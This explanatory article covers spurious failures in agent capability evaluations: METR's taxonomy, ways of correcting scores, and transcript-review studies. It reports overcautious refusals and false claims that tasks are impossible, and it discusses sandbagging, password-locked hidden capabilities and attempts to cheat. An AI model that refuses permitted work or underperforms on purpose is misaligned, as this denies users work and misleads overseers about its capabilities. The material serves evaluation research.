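# Spurious agent failures and the underestimation of capability in agent evaluations

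## What a spurious failure is and why it matters for safety

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons, calls a tool such as a command line, sees the result, and continues until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on sets of tasks, partly to learn whether a model could do something dangerous without human help. A spurious failure is a failed run whose cause is easy to fix, would affect almost any kind of task, and is unrelated to the underlying model's capabilities. For example, the program may have cut off the model's instructions, or a tool may have crashed.

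METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents, introduced this sense of the term in guidelines from March 2024. It often partners with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

An evaluator who treats spurious failures as evidence of inability will underrate the model. This is a nuisance for a team choosing a coding assistant. When the test is supposed to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, underrating it could lead the evaluator to judge a dangerous model safe.

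### How an agent evaluation runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A grader is the logic that scores an attempt, often a program that checks the files the agent left behind. The transcript is the full log of the run, which Anthropic distinguishes from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The scaffold is the program around the model that builds its prompts and runs its tool calls. A score always reflects the model and the scaffold together, which is a problem because the evaluator usually wants to know about the model.

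METR describes its current routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold and try the pair on a small development set of tasks. At this stage they do elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, scaffolding or further training, and they make tweaks to address spurious failures. They then run each task in a separate, larger test set six times independently, for roughly a thousand runs in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and METR often has to restart runs. Human reviewers check suspicious runs before METR computes results. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

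The result is a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's example evaluation protocol, which accompanied the 2024 guidelines, used an earlier version that a reader can compute by hand. METR sorted tasks into levels. Tasks at level 0 take one to four minutes, and tasks at each further level take four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and calculates the horizon in hours as H = 4^L / 60. In one of METR's illustrations, an agent solves every task at level 0, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at levels 1 to 4, and none at higher levels. The total is 3.34, so the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

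A developer can then tie decisions to the number. The protocol proposes thresholds for holding a model's weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy), using the model internally, deploying it, or building a larger successor. METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered a very conservative bound of one hour. For a model with a horizon below that, METR thought none of these actions was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm.

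Test results still inform judgements about dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on such capabilities. How an evaluator classifies individual runs can greatly change the measured result. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR scored its attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if METR scored them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust and based its conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

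### A failed run and METR's definition

The guidelines' first example of a spurious failure is a bug in the agent's code that misformats the prompt and truncates the task instructions. Suppose the task is to find duplicate transactions in payment data, one of the longer tasks in METR's suite. The full instructions describe the data, explain how to treat currencies and time zones, and name the file where the agent must save its answer. When the scaffold assembles the prompt, it drops everything after the first paragraph. The model reads that it should look for duplicates, opens the data, writes a sensible program, saves the output under a name it chose, and submits. The grader does not find the required file and records a zero.

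This run did not test whether the model can handle currencies and time zones as the task specifies. A human expert given the same incomplete page would also have scored zero. A zero was certain whether or not the model had the skill, so the likelihood ratio is one, and an evaluator who knows about the bug should not change their estimate of the model's skill because of this run.

METR's protocol tells evaluators who need 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold to keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, or else to treat the model as above it. The extra runs guard against bad luck, but not against a bug that affects every run, which produces a low score with a misleadingly narrow interval. Anthropic similarly notes that trials are not independent when they fail because of the same limit in the environment, and adds that when a frontier model fails a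 task on every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts, as METR's protocol asks whenever a run scores below the maximum.

Uncorrected spurious failures can halve an agent's measured horizon. If a bug ruined every run on tasks of one to four hours for the agent with a horizon of 1.7 hours, and the agent would otherwise have succeeded on half of those runs, the total L would drop from 3.34 to 2.84. Its measured horizon would fall to about 51 minutes, below METR's one-hour line, even though the model was the same.

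In the guidelines METR gives spurious failures three properties:

- They are unrelated to the underlying level of capability.
- A relatively small amount of training data, some work on the scaffold, or a bug fix can remove them.
- They are insensitive to the kind of task, so that a fix which works on one set of tasks will work on nearly all others.

The truncated prompt has all three, since one correction to the code restores the instructions everywhere.

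Bugs are the clearest spurious failures, but METR also counts some behaviour that is more debatable because the model itself produced it. It counts ethical refusals, because a little fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) would probably remove them. It also counts submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of the token budget left, because the scaffold could display the remaining budget and remind the model to check. METR reasons that the best disposition for a product can differ from the best one for a test, and that a disposition someone can easily change doesn't limit ability. The category excludes failures whose fix might hurt performance on other kinds of task, which METR calls trade-offs. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks each step too carefully could easily be made to check less, but it might then do worse on other tasks. METR calls a failure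 with no obvious fix "real".

This definition is provisional. METR released the guidelines as part of a collection for testing dangerous autonomous capabilities, along with the task suite, some software and the example protocol. It labelled the collection version 0.1, described it as a "beta", and warned that the elicitation method could underestimate capability if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, or overestimate it if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. According to the guidelines, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, and had not confirmed by experiment that its types of failure are natural clusters or behave as it expected. It asked readers to treat the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

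The guesses have nonetheless lasted. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, published a best-practice document called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It largely excludes agent testing and refers readers to METR's protocol, among other works. The checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, includes a similar item, detecting and fixing "egregious failures". Wide use is some evidence that practitioners find the idea workable, but it does not confirm that the categories are the right ones.

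### Why a failure proves less than a success

The case for correcting these failures is that one genuine success shows a model can do a task, while a failed run rules out only one of the set-ups that someone might try. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude more generally, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. A claim that a model is safe because it is weak needs an upper bound. A raw score that includes spurious failures is a poor substitute, since it may be well below what the same agent would achieve after an afternoon of debugging.

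METR wants a corrected score to reflect what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, which is still not a true upper bound. Evaluators should be able to say that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, but they need not rule out that another team might find one that works after trying a hundred strategies. Barnett and Thiergart's objection therefore still applies to anyone who treats a corrected score as an upper bound.

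In practice METR also uses other evidence. For its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered the historical trend, assurances from OpenAI, and the observation that agents rarely do as well in messy real settings as on benchmarks. That last observation is a reasonable objection to the worry about underestimation, because benchmarks may overstate real-world performance enough to offset bugs that lower scores. But the gap was observed in past agents, and there is no reason to expect its size to match the effect of any particular bug.

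Spurious failures are only one of the obstacles to establishing an upper bound on capability through testing. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, it could not bound the model's capabilities from above, and said that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Spurious failures and the shortage of hard tasks are connected. The Codex-Max report notes that many benchmarks eventually reach a point where the only unsolved tasks are broken, unfair or mislabelled, so as models get stronger, a larger share of their remaining failures may be spurious.

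METR gives several reasons for measuring what a model could do after moderate enhancement, not just what it can do as it stands. The developer may release the weights, someone may steal them, or an employee may modify the model. Even if the weights are secure, many users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest of them will get it to do. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

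METR's remaining reason is that an outside evaluator may not trust the developer, and may fear that someone has tuned the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the relevant abilities. Active elicitation makes this harder, but how much harder depends on the method. *The Elicitation Game* tested models whose makers had deliberately hidden a capability, including "password-locked" models, which perform at full strength only when the prompt contains a certain password. Prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a code-generation task, where the models were locked by a more robust method. METR suggests, but does not require, running the entire evaluation on a password-locked model as a check.

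These reasons do not apply equally to every spurious failure. A truncated prompt is the evaluator's mistake, and it would need correcting even if nobody ever altered or attacked the model. Counting a refusal as a hidden success, by contrast, makes sense if someone could train the refusal away or get past it with prompting, but it overstates the danger to the extent that the refusal would hold in use.

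### The difference from sandbagging

A model can also score too low because it underperforms on purpose, which is usually called sandbagging. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, describes sandbagging as strategic underperformance in evaluations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation (too little effort to bring out what the model can do) and deception by the model.

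Spurious failures and sandbagging both leave the evaluator with a score below the model's ability, but they have to be detected differently. A reviewer can see a truncated prompt or an open ethical refusal in the transcript. A model that sandbags well would produce what looks like an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer would probably count it as a real failure. A small fix also might not bring out the ability that such a model is hiding.

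METR checks for spurious failures and sandbagging separately. In the Codex-Max evaluation, its staff read many failed runs of an earlier checkpoint of the model and found some that seemed spurious, on tasks that had ambiguous instructions or involved tools the agent did not have. To check for sandbagging, they looked for signs of intent in the model's written reasoning and compared its results with expectations and with other benchmarks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the earlier use of AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in the same way. For Codex-Max, METR also relied on OpenAI's statements that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not independently verify these statements. It found no evidence of sandbagging and thought it unlikely, but called its evidence weak and said it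 was less confident than it would like to be.

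## How to tell spurious failures from real ones

METR sorts failed runs by how easily someone could fix the cause. A failure is spurious if it has a fix that works almost everywhere, a trade-off if the fix might do harm on other tasks, and real if there is no obvious fix. Real failures include misunderstanding a tricky technical concept and failing to use information from earlier in a long task. In one example of a trade-off, an agent forgets something important because its notes to itself are too short. Longer notes would help, but on another task they might fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

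Evaluators correct spurious failures and leave real ones in the score, so a wrong label changes the result.

### The kinds of spurious failure

METR divides spurious failures into those caused by bugs and those caused by the agent underperforming. Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. Underperformance may come from the model's disposition (its habits of behaviour), poor tools or a gap in general knowledge. It is spurious only if one fix would work almost everywhere.

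| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Disposition: refusal | The model declines the task on ethical grounds |
| Disposition: false claim of inability | The model writes that a language model cannot use the internet, although it has a browser |
| Disposition: giving up | The model settles for an easier version of the task with plenty of its token budget left |
| Disposition: waiting for a human | The model stops to ask for approval, although nobody is there to give it |
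| Disposition: bad formatting | The model does not follow a simple format that the instructions specify |
| Tooling | The scaffold lacks Python packages that the agent needs |
| General knowledge | The model does not know the current date |
| Agent bug | The prompt gives the wrong syntax for a tool |
| Task bug | The instructions are ambiguous, and the grader rejects a reasonable reading of them |
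| Infrastructure bug | The agent waits so long in a queue for the model's reply that an online session expires |

Most of these examples come from METR. The example of missing packages comes from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which describes how researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, found packages missing from the default scaffold of a cybersecurity benchmark.

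METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply that knowledge. A failure from not knowing the current date is therefore spurious, but a failure from not knowing a fact that matters for only one task is real.

Task bugs also include difficulties that the human testers never faced. A difficulty rating based on how long the testers took can mislead if they relied on information that the agent cannot get, or if a website blocks the agent because it behaves like a bot. Some task bugs are in the grading. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found one in CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. In one task, the agent must give the colour of a line in a graph, and the grader accepts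 "blue" but marks "light blue" as wrong.

### Three tests for failures of disposition

Bad habits are harder to classify than bugs. METR expects a spurious failure of disposition to pass three tests:

- An attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no expertise in the field and no special knowledge of the task, can spot the mistake and correct it.
- GPT-4 can learn, with training, to identify examples of the mistake with high accuracy.
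- The mistake recurs, and mostly in the same direction.

If a non-expert can correct the mistake, the model did not fail for lack of expertise. It also matters whether the errors all go in the same direction, because one instruction can offset a constant bias. If a model always assumes the task should be easier than it is, and concludes that a file must be missing, adding a sentence to its prompt is enough to correct it. A model that sometimes overestimates difficulty and sometimes underestimates it needs better judgement, which no single sentence can supply. METR therefore lists misjudging how many tokens an approach will use as a real failure when the errors go both ways.

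The GPT-4 test is outdated. METR wrote it in March 2024, when a mistake that GPT-4 could reliably recognise was probably shallow. Today's models can also recognise many errors in expert reasoning, so an evaluator who substituted a current model would classify real failures as spurious. The test with a non-expert human doesn't have this problem.

### Borderline cases

METR treats a browsing tool's failure to display an important part of one web page as a trade-off rather than a bug, because the repair would be special code for that page. An evaluator who wrote such code for every page in the test would fit the agent to the test without improving it on the rest of the web. A browser that crashed on every page would have an ordinary bug, because one repair would fix it everywhere.

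Another of METR's trade-offs involves an agent that checks its steps until it runs out of tokens. This failure might well pass all three tests, because a lay reader can see the endless checking, a model could learn to recognise it, and the error is always in the same direction. But the tests do not cover how the correction would affect other tasks. The fix must also be safe to apply everywhere, as it is when the scaffold reminds a hasty agent to check its work.

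Other pairs of failures look alike but belong in different categories. Abandoning the whole task with budget to spare is spurious. Abandoning one approach too soon is a trade-off, since an agent can also waste its budget by persisting with a bad approach. Doing arithmetic without code when code was available is also a trade-off, but getting the arithmetic wrong when the agent had to do it without code is a real failure.

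Some cases do not fit the scheme well. AssistantBench, a web search benchmark, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the information they needed, because they were unsure that it was sufficient. This could be seen as a badly worded task, an over-cautious model, or obedience. Deleting the instruction would be easy, but it would also encourage agents that had found nothing to guess, so the failure is probably closest to a trade-off.

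### What one institute found in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute searched for faults of this kind in its own cybersecurity tests. It had tested nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two developers it calls A and B. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. That produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words.

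The agent worked in a Linux virtual machine with a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a tool for submitting the string. It could submit any number of guesses. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right string, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold inserted a message telling it to continue.

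The pass rates didn't suggest a problem. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. Staff then read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright or set off warnings about the developer's usage policy. Models A1, B2 and B3 started work but later stopped and declared the task impossible, asked for help, or gave the user instructions.

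Transcript length showed how serious B4's refusals were. Transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes, but about 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages. In those long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this into the tool for submitting answers, which treated it as another wrong guess. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In at least 30% of its attempts, it never engaged with the task.

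The institute also measured how often a model's messages included a tool call. In this scaffold nearly all of them should, but for B1, B2 and B3 fewer than 75% did. Hardly any tool calls were malformed, so a faulty interface probably doesn't explain the low rates. On ten tasks that no model solved, A1, B2 and B3 wrote more long messages as the attempt went on, and these tended to coincide with gaps in tool use. Almost all of B4's messages included a tool call, because each refusal was itself a tool call. An evaluator who had looked only at this rate would have missed the worst fault in the data. Staff found it by combining several measures, which the institute recommends.

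Finally, staff searched the transcripts for set phrases and had another model, GPT-4.1, scan messages from a subset of the attempts for statements such as claims that the task was unsolvable. In the scans of unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The newest models, A4 and B5, almost never did. However, the phrase search found a stock refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy flag in 31%. These results are compatible because the search counted any transcript that contained the phrase even once, while the scans measured the share of messages, and only on selected tasks. B5 had largely stopped giving up midway, but refusals and policy filters may still have caused it to fail some tasks.

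B4's refusals easily pass METR's three tests. Cases where a model stops midway are harder to judge. A model that declares a solvable task impossible after a few attempts gives up too easily, but one that stops after trying everything it knows may have reached the limit of its ability, and the two could write similar final messages.

The institute could not settle such cases, because its data do not show whether different prompting, a different agent design or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) would have fixed a given fault. It thinks B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate, but did not rerun the tasks to find out. By its own account, its scans were also crude. GPT-4.1 read one message at a time, without the tool calls or hidden reasoning, and staff only spot-checked its labels. The study is strong evidence that ordinary pass rates can mask serious faults, but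 weaker evidence about how many of the failures were spurious.

### Using models to read transcripts

According to METR's *autonomy evals guide*, detecting and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must do this work anyway, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show the actions that led to it. They say better benchmarks would not make the work unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee everything an agent will do. Their audit of τ-Bench Airline, a test of simulated customer service, supports this. They looked first at tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse, then had models judge the failed runs, and checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database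 or grading errors.

A more practical objection is that model judges are unreliable, so evaluators would have to evaluate the judges too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is more true of some behaviours than others.

A model that reads whole transcripts seems to detect refusals more reliably than a keyword search. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed clear refusals that used other language. They then had a model read whole transcripts and sort them into four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the model scored an F1 of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred. F1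 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found.

Even so, the results drew attention to models that abandoned a task and blamed an unsolvable puzzle or a broken environment, and Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of indirect refusal to include these cases. That is reasonable when the excuse is false, but sometimes the environment really is broken, and the failure should then be classified as a bug. They advise first checking for faults outside the agent's control, using signs such as "command not found", connection timeouts and truncated tool output.

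Models are much worse at recognising faults in the environment. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 92% and 96% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty, but only 66% and 73% of the tasks the models flagged were among those judged faulty. An evaluator who trusted these flags would excuse real failures and overstate capability. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. An earlier review by a team at Amazon reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

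Mohl and colleagues built automated scanners for four kinds of benchmark flaw, and those for tool failures agreed least with human graders. Their F1 score was 0.27 with GPT-5.4 and 0.14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with wide margins of error. GPT-5.4 found about three quarters of the true cases, but the published figures imply that only about one in six of its flags was correct. Failed commands are common in agent runs, and the scanners often lacked the information needed to identify which ones mattered. A missing Python package can be a spurious failure in some benchmarks, but CORE-Bench's designers left packages out on purpose because setting up the environment is part of the task.

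The human labels are not fully reliable either. Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders may have missed flaws in long transcripts, and the graders could see the scanners' output while they worked. Some faults, including many errors in the scoring code, also do not appear in a transcript.

These weaknesses matter for interpreting the largest of these reviews, in which Kapoor and colleagues collected 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks and had GPT-5 examine 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. Their rubric covered whether the agent violated an instruction, failed in its use of tools, corrected its own errors, verified its answer, took a shortcut, or met an "environmental barrier" such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. GPT-5 found at least one such barrier in 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode (a test of scientific programming),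 and 40% on CORE-Bench.

It would be a mistake to conclude that roughly half of those failures were spurious, because agents often get past barriers. On SciCode, GPT-5 also found barriers in 28% of the runs that passed at least part of the task. Tool errors were even less informative there, since they appeared in 98% of failed runs and in every run that at least partly succeeded. On AssistantBench, barriers were almost absent from successful runs, but the rubric counted them only in runs that ended without a final answer, which nearly always fail. Kapoor and colleagues checked 116 flagged runs by hand and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. However, they checked only the rubrics for instructions and verification, not the one for barriers, and did not measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

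Even an accurate label would not show that the fault caused the failure. If the browser had not crashed, for example, the agent might have succeeded, or it might have made a mistake on the next page. To find out, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and replay the run, which was beyond their computing budget.

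## How to correct the failures and report the score

In METR's method, the evaluator does some basic elicitation, repairs the agent on the development set, and then corrects the easily fixable failures that still turn up on the test set. These corrections stand in for improvements that another team could probably make with moderate effort, so the evaluator doesn't have to improve the agent as far as possible.

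### Preparing the agent

In its guidelines, METR asks for at least some fine-tuning first, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and works towards a goal on its own. The scaffold has to let the model reason step by step, run commands and read the output, and handle tasks that are too long for its context window. METR published a few simple agents that could be used, but it expected AI developers to have much better ones. An evaluator with several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best. If a new model is noticeably worse than earlier generations at basics such as following a tool's format, it probably needs more elicitation before testing.

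The evaluator then runs the agent on the development set, finds the most important causes of failure, addresses them, and repeats the process. The evaluator must fix every spurious failure or patch over it by correcting individual runs by hand. For trade-offs and real failures, the evaluator tries further training or a better scaffold, taking care not to overfit the agent to these tasks. METR suggests writing a separate set of training tasks for this purpose.

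The evaluator can stop the loop after handling all the spurious failures and either addressing every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, addressing the top five. Without the limit of five, the loop might never end, because an agent that no longer refuses or crashes gets further into its tasks and meets new difficulties. A good-faith attempt to fix a real failure counts as addressing it, even if the failure persists.

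The number five is arbitrary, and how soon an evaluator reaches it depends on how finely they divide the failures. Someone who lists short notes, lost notes and misread notes as three types will reach five sooner than someone who calls them all poor memory. A developer that wanted a low score could exploit this, so readers of an evaluation need to see the list of types, not just a statement that the loop is complete.

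METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could carry it out in about a month with a few million dollars.

### Correcting failures on the test set

The evaluator then runs the agent on the test set and identifies every failure. METR permits three remedies for a spurious failure: fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR does not rank them, but they differ a lot in cost and in how much unearned credit they can give the agent.

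Rerunning is usually the most expensive correction, because the evaluator pays for the whole attempt again. Under METR's protocol, the computing budget for a task is at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do it, so rerunning a week-long task could cost as much as two weeks of an expert's work. The advantage of rerunning is that the agent gets credit only if it completes the task.

Some bias can remain if the evaluator reruns only the failures. Suppose a faulty tool cuts an agent's chance of success from 50% to 25%. The evaluator keeps the quarter of affected runs that succeeded and reruns the rest with a working tool, and half of those succeed. The final success rate is 62.5%, higher than the 50% the agent would have achieved with a working tool from the start. Rerunning every affected run, including the successes, would remove this bias.

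Patching takes fewer resources than a rerun when the agent has already done much of the work. The evaluator might restart a crashed browser, or replace the agent's request for human approval with a decision to go ahead, and let it continue. This requires a saved copy of the agent and its environment, and replaying runs this way was too expensive for Kapoor and colleagues in their much larger review. A patch can also give the agent too much help. Telling it the correct syntax for a tool is harmless, but telling it which file to search may solve the hardest part of the task. METR's test with a non-expert helps to identify such patches, because a correction that needs expert knowledge probably supplies some of the skill the task is supposed to measure.

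Counting the run as a success takes almost no work, but it carries the greatest risk of over-crediting the agent. It is reasonable when the agent has finished the work and the grader wrongly rejects a correct answer such as "light blue", but much less so when the agent refused at the outset. Model B4 in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* would get credit for more than 200 attempts in which it never engaged with the task. Full credit still gives a useful upper bound. If the score stays below a danger threshold even when every spurious failure counts as a success, the evaluator can skip the reruns.

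Real failures stay in the score. Nobody knows an easy way to fix them, so crediting the agent would mean assuming the ability that the test is supposed to measure. METR allows one exception, in which an evaluator working on the development set may decide to patch over a particular real failure both there and on the test set. This makes the result more generous to the agent.

METR lets the evaluator either correct trade-offs on the test set as if they were spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix at least the five most important types on the development set and then leave whatever remains. Suppose an agent's notes are too short for some tasks and too long for others. Correcting each run separately gives the agent ideal notes every time, which no single scaffold setting could do, so the score is probably too high. If the evaluator instead chooses one compromise setting on the development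 set, the failures that setting still causes will count. The evaluator should choose an approach before seeing the test results, since otherwise it would be easy to pick whichever gave the more convenient score.

### A worked example

The effect of corrections is easy to calculate with METR's 2024 formula for the time horizon in hours, H = 4^L / 60, where L is the sum of the success rates at each level. For example, an agent might attempt ten tasks at each level, once each. The evaluator reads the failed runs and finds that two are spurious, one because of a truncated prompt at level 2 and the other because of a refusal at level 3. The table shows the score before correction, the score if the evaluator counts both runs as successes, and the score if the evaluator reruns both and only the level 2 run succeeds.

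| Level | Human working time | Uncorrected | Both counted as successes | Both rerun, one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total L | | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
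| Horizon H | | 0.81 hours | 1.07 hours | 0.93 hours |

METR's one-hour line corresponds to an L of about 2.95. The agent is below that line before correction. Correcting two of the 70 runs moves it above the line if both count as successes, but it stays below if one of the reruns fails.

The evaluator should expect about one of the two reruns to succeed. Among the runs without a spurious failure, the agent succeeded on six of nine at level 2 and three of nine at level 3. If the two affected tasks are of typical difficulty, its chances of success on the reruns are two-thirds and one-third, which add an expected 0.1 to L. Dropping the two runs instead of rerunning them also gives a total of 2.9.

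With so few runs, the evaluator could not conclude with 95% confidence from any of these scores that the agent is below the line. If the runs are independent, the interval around the uncorrected score is about 24 to 100 minutes. The evaluator would need many more runs to narrow it, and the choice of remedy would then affect the score more than chance would.

An extra 0.1 in the success rate at any level raises the horizon by about 15%. But METR's suite had only one or two tasks at the highest levels, so a single run there could have a much larger effect. If a level has two tasks and the agent attempts each once, one credited success adds 0.5 to L and doubles the horizon. METR now estimates horizons by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The arithmetic is different, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score each run before fitting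 the curve.

### Safeguards against a score that is too low

A developer that wants to release a model may prefer a low score. As METR points out in its protocol, a model trained as a helpful assistant will usually do badly on long autonomous tasks unless someone puts effort into elicitation, so a developer can hide the model's abilities by putting in very little. METR proposed that outside evaluators do the elicitation themselves or check the developer's report. A weaker option was to rely on a public statement from the developer and hope that whistleblowers would expose a false one.

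Evaluators must not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the score. METR treats a significantly lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. A third party can also review the transcripts of the test runs to check that every run scored as a failure has a summary of what went wrong and an acceptable reason for leaving it uncorrected. For example, the evaluators may have tried to fix a real failure on the development set without success, or a fix that worked there may not have worked on the test runs.

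METR also lists patterns that should prompt a closer look. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or something may be crashing. If it does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluators may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks, and they should try a less specialised version. Success rates should also fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. In METR's example, an agent succeeds on only 70% of level 1 tasks but on 20% of month-long ones. The formula gives it a horizon of 2.8 hours, which METR advises readers to assume is misleading. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses.

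Evaluators can test the whole procedure by applying it to a model whose abilities they already know. METR recommends a reference model such as GPT-4, although it had not yet worked out what score to expect. It also suggests a password-locked model. Evaluators who follow the procedure without the password should get the same final score as they would for an unlocked model.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning could recover password-locked models' hidden abilities surprisingly easily. On tasks that required long written answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which could be hard to obtain if the model is better at the task than the people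 demonstrating it. It also does not show how much a model would gain from better tools or scaffolds, which matters a great deal for agents. A procedure that recovers a password-locked model's abilities might still fail on a model that underperforms because of its own goals, since *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such a model may be harder to elicit.

At the end, the evaluators write a report explaining why each imperfect test run fell short and discussing any warning signs. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically and that they believe any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, METR would later have these declarations checked by asking another team to try to do much better and by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve.

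A safety margin is an allowance for abilities that a model might gain after the test through further elicitation, larger training runs or the passage of time. The evaluator adds it to the measured score before comparing the result with a threshold. METR gives no standard size, because the right margin depends on the decision. For example, the margin for releasing a model's weights should cover any fine-tuning that other people might do. If a team tries for a month to bring out much greater capabilities and fails, METR regards this as moderately good evidence that nobody else could do so without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in agent design could make the same improvement easy a year later.

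### Discretion and spurious successes

These rules leave evaluators a lot of freedom, which they could use to inflate scores. The safeguards do little to prevent this. The third-party review focuses on runs scored as failures, so it could miss a run that the evaluator wrongly changed to a success. The rule on exclusions and reruns forbids only reductions in the score. METR accepts that its method can err in either direction, depending on which failures the evaluator misclassifies.

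METR is much stricter about corrections that lower the score. A spurious success is a run that passes because of a fault in the task or grader, or because the model has memorised the solution. METR was concerned that evaluators could game the result by declaring many successes spurious. It therefore recommends altering and rerunning a task only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if new human testers find it significantly easier than the original testers did. To exclude a task as memorised, evaluators need more than an unexpectedly high score. They need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotes from an existing solution.

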